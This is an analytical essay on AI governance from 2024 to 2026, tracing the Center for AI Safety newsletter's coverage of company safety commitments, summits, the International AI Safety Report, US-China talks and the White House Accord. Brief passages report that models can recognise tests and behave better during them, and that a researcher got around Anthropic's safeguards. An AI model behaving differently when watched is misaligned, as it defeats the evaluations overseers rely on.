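CAIS reported that the companies had agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, keep risks below those thresholds, and potentially halt development or release if they could not. It rightly said that this amounted to adopting safety frameworks like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but "potentially" understates the promise. The companies said that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France, a deadline that CAIS omitted. More companies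 had joined by February 2025, according to an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

CAIS accepted that such frameworks are useful as one layer of protection among several. But persuading companies to adopt them had been a central aim of AI safety campaigners, and if the companies kept their word, the campaigners had largely achieved it. Further effort on this aim would bring diminishing returns.

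CAIS wrote that the weakness of a framework is that nobody can enforce it, so a company can violate it "without serious repercussions". Even at companies with good intentions, pressure to make a profit weakens safety practices. CAIS cited former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot govern themselves. It concluded that governments must pass binding laws, and suggested starting with computing power. AI developers need advanced chips, which are scarce, so legal duties on chip designers, manufacturers and cloud providers would let governments see who is building what.

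The argument makes a stronger case that promises are not enough than that law will do better. Companies that would bend their own policies for profit will also lobby against legislation, and a new government can undo its predecessor's rules, as happened to the American executive order. The advantage of a law is that a company bound by it cannot change it alone.

A reader's reply, printed beneath the issue, challenged the claim about repercussions. The reader agreed that law is stronger and that even perfectly observed frameworks would probably not prevent the worst outcomes, but argued that a company that breaks a public promise looks untrustworthy to regulators, the public and its own staff. If it used the promise to sell a product, it may face claims of deceptive advertising, and a listed company may be liable for misleading its shareholders. The reader added that large organisations find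 it hard to dismantle established teams and procedures, and that in many industries voluntary practice was the first step towards regulation. The reader also worried that if campaigners dismiss each promise as soon as companies make it, companies have less reason to make the next one.

### How the promises held up

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) returned to the subject a year later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and Opus 4 was the first model it released under level 3, which is for models that might substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the warning signs for level 4 before any model reached level 3. It deleted that promise in October 2024 and had not defined the warning signs when Opus 4 came out. Shortly before the release,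 it also relaxed a security rule so that its level 3 protections no longer had to stop employees from stealing the model if they already had access to the systems that process it.

CAIS took this as proof that voluntary governance is fragile, and it was right on the central point. The case also shows a gap in the reader's reply. Most of the consequences on the reader's list fall on a company that breaks its promise, but Anthropic rewrote its promise in published revisions, which does a company much less harm. The policy still led Anthropic to add the level 3 protections, though CAIS doubted that they were strong enough and reported that one researcher had got around them.

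Google's conduct that spring is a better test of the consequences of a breach. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported the omission two weeks later and said that it broke promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit. Google published a short card 22 days after the release and a fuller account of the tests on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation, but told TIME that it had given the model to the British institute only after release. A year earlier, CAIS had credited only Google DeepMind with properly sharing its models before release.

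Whether Google broke its promises depends on the promise. The Seoul signatories agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks but set no date, so a late report did not clearly break that promise. Google also said it had run its own safety tests before release. Its silence about outside testers is harder to defend, because the signatories had promised to explain how governments and others were involved, if at all, and Google did not name the institute until TIME asked in August. Calling the release "experimental" was a poor excuse once Google had offered the model to all its free users.

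Google therefore got bad publicity, as the reader had predicted, but only after the public had the model. Nolan (2025) noted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. When several companies fall short at once, each risks less damage to its reputation.

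The most serious evidence for CAIS came in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported on the latest AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The grades rest on judgment and warrant caution, because the Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and several of the reviewers are well-known advocates of stricter control. The finding about pauses is easier to check, since the companies publish their policies, and it concerns the firmest promise they made in Seoul.

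The reader was right that voluntary practice could lead to law. California and the EU now expect large developers to have safety frameworks, which would have been hard to require before companies had produced any. Britain moved more slowly. In issue 34, CAIS was reassured by the British government's plan for "targeted, binding requirements", and during the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said that Labour would require leading companies to share their test results. By February 2025, as TIME recounted, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach.

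## From Paris to the end of 2026

### One line on Paris

The companies that made the Seoul commitments had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) covered that summit in one sentence more than three weeks later, among the links at the end of *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. CAIS reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the summit's statement, but didn't explain what the statement contained or why the two governments refused.

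The neighbouring issues add little about the Paris summit. *AI Safety Newsletter #46*, published eighteen days before it, covered the change of American president, a new test for AI models and an online course from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and did not mention Paris. Issue 47, on 6 February, led with reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and named the summit only in a link to the International AI Safety Report. Issue 48 came out a week after the summit closed, but CAIS filled it with its own research and left out the usual links.

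About sixty countries and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which dealt more with access, jobs and energy use than with catastrophic risks. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The United States gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned Europe against excessive regulation. CAIS mentioned both refusals in a single line, without distinguishing Britain's wish for more on security from the American delegation's broader objections.

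The newsletter's most useful comment on the Paris summit came in passing at the end of March, when *AI Safety Newsletter #50* noted that OpenAI had avoided the term "AI safety" altogether in its advice to the Trump administration. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) thought the likely reason was the administration's "rejection of the language of AI safety", which Vance had displayed in Paris. This was an inference, and CAIS presented it as one, but it told readers more about the summit's effects than the link had.

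CAIS also did not report whether companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, though it had argued in issue 36 that such promises were insufficient. It linked to Meta's new framework in issue 47 and to a draft from xAI in issue 49, but did not mention that both companies had made this promise. By March 2025, the evaluation group METR had found published policies from twelve companies, while the commitments had twenty signatories.

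### Deterrence instead of declarations

Issue 49 led with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which takes a very different approach to international politics. In it, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI consider what would happen if a state tried to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. The state could threaten its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project, for instance with cyberattacks, and the threat of sabotage alone might deter it. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

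The Center for AI Safety said that clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres far from cities would keep such a standoff stable. States would have to agree on at least the first two, so the strategy needs some diplomacy. Citing the writer Robert Wright, a reader commented beneath the issue that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects. The reader wondered whether the apparent absence of sabotage meant that rivals expected to gain more from spying.

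### The International AI Safety Report

Sunak's proposed panel of experts became the advisory body for the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. CAIS had compared the panel with the UN's climate panel in two issues in autumn 2023, but it paid much less attention to what the experts later wrote.

| Edition | Published | Place in the newsletter | Some main findings |
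|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024, before Seoul | No headline | Experts disagreed on whether progress would be slow or extremely rapid; no technique gave numerical guarantees of safety |
| First full report | January 2025, before Paris | One link, in issue 47 | Risks fall into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole; governments must often decide on weak evidence |
| Second report | February 2026, before New Delhi | No headline | Models had reached gold-medal level on mathematics olympiad problems; some could tell tests from real use |

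None of the three editions was the subject of a headline story, though a link at the end of an issue would not show up in the headlines.

The one link is also slightly misleading, because the Center for AI Safety wrote that the UK government had published "its" report. A subscriber could easily have taken the report for a statement of British policy. Britain commissioned the work and hosted the secretariat, but 96 independent experts contributed, and thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel.

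The first full report also described an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late. In issue 26, CAIS had used a similar idea, the Collingridge dilemma, to justify the first safety institutes. The second report is even more directly relevant to the institutes and the EU's Code, because both rely on tests, and a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than it does for its users. The report also noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons.

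The AI report is comparable to the climate panel's work in its method, since both groups review existing research instead of doing their own and neither recommends particular policies. The comparison is much weaker for the report's authority. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute those lines later. The AI report's writers had the final say over their text. This control let them work quickly. They produced an interim report within seven months of Bletchley and two short updates between the first and second full reports, whereas a full climate assessment takes five to seven years. But it also made the report easy for governments to disown. The United States backed the 2025 edition but, as TIME reported, not the 2026 one. Line-by-line approval might not have prevented this, since President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the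 climate panel itself in January 2026.

The interim report also supported the concern in issue 24 that AI lacks the settled science behind the climate panel, because its experts could not agree even on how fast AI would advance. Setting out such disagreements still helps ministers who would otherwise hear only from the most confident people. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which is closer to the climate panel, at least in its mandate.

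### The institutes under new names

CAIS reported the changes at the British and American institutes in a few links. In issue 47 it noted that Elizabeth Kelly had left as director of the American institute. In issue 49 it added that the American institute had partnered with Scale AI for independent evaluations, and that the British institute had "rebranded" as the AI Security Institute. Readers of issue 49 could at least see CAIS's ties to Scale, because both main stories named the company or its chief executive as a partner.

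"Rebranded" fairly describes much of what happened in Britain. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name three days after the Paris summit and said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. Yet the institute kept working on loss of control, one of its original subjects. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

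The American change went further. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still arrange voluntary tests with companies, but it would also assess rival countries' AI and resist what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. CAIS, which had welcomed the institute in 2023 as an aid to regulation, did not mention the renaming in a headline.

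### From New Delhi to the US–China dialogue

India opened the fourth summit in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, which had refused to endorse the Paris declaration. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and committed them to little. Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The Center for AI Safety's list of newsletter issues has no 2026 title that mentions the summit. Issue 68, published that February, led with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and issue 69 led with the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

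The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) was more interested in talks between the United States and China. In May, its *AISN #73* opened with a story on Trump's visit to Beijing, which said that the two countries' leaders had met "to discuss AI safety", though AI was only one of the subjects. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, China's foreign ministry said that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the coming talks alongside trade and investment as the visit's most important achievements. The two governments had last held such a dialogue two years earlier, in May 2024.

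The plan became more definite in September. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the 20th. The two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi Jinping then spent three days at the White House. According to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the outcome was a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

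Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) led *AISN #82* with these talks and with discussions of AI at the UN General Assembly. It is the only 2026 issue whose title names negotiations between governments. According to the title, the two countries "Begin a Dialogue", although the agreement in May and a round of talks in 2024 came earlier. The choice of lead story was still sound, because a notification channel, though modest, may matter more than a broad declaration if one government has to decide quickly whether a failing AI system is an accident or an attack. The channel is also similar to the escalation protocols that Hendrycks and his co-authors had called for.

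The channel will work only if each side believes the other's messages. Lim and Kok described deep mistrust, including accusations that China had stolen AI technology, although experts saw some room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. Severe software flaws threaten both countries. In late October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #84* a series of such flaws and attacks in which AI had played a large part. Some experts were calling the series "Black October".

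Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's archive (2026) has no headline about the meeting. Issue 85 led with the American midterm elections and issue 86 with accusations of recklessness against Anthropic.

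### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day issue 82 came out, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The newsletter had published *Superintelligence Strategy*, so its readers would probably otherwise have taken the term to mean machines far beyond human ability.

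The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. The Accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more guarded and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

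The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had responded much more warmly to an earlier set of White House promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to search their models for dangerous abilities and share information about risks. CAIS's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported them and called such promises "essential". Its *AI Safety Newsletter #16* described them as "timely and technically well-informed" and supported them as a precedent for binding legislation.

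That hope partly came true three months later in an executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers of the largest models to notify the government when they trained one and to share their test results, the Center for AI Safety reported in issue 25. It also proved hard to hold companies to their promises. In issue 47, the Center for AI Safety reported that OpenAI appeared to have broken one by releasing Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, without publishing its safety evaluations. OpenAI later published the missing document, and issue 49 linked to it without mentioning the earlier complaint.

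By October 2026, CAIS no longer wrote with enthusiasm. Hiscott and Hendrycks introduced the Accord neutrally, as a document "detailing voluntary commitments to AI safety practices". They followed it with a story on Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down. The change in tone fits what CAIS had learned from Seoul and from Anthropic's revisions to its policy.

However, the Accord goes further than the promises CAIS had praised in 2023 by giving an auditor the general task of checking whether a company's safety procedures work. The earlier promises included some testing by outside experts but gave nobody that task. The auditor reports to the board and could notice when a company quietly stops following its own rules. But no authority can punish a company that ignores the auditor, so the weakness CAIS identified in issue 36 remains.
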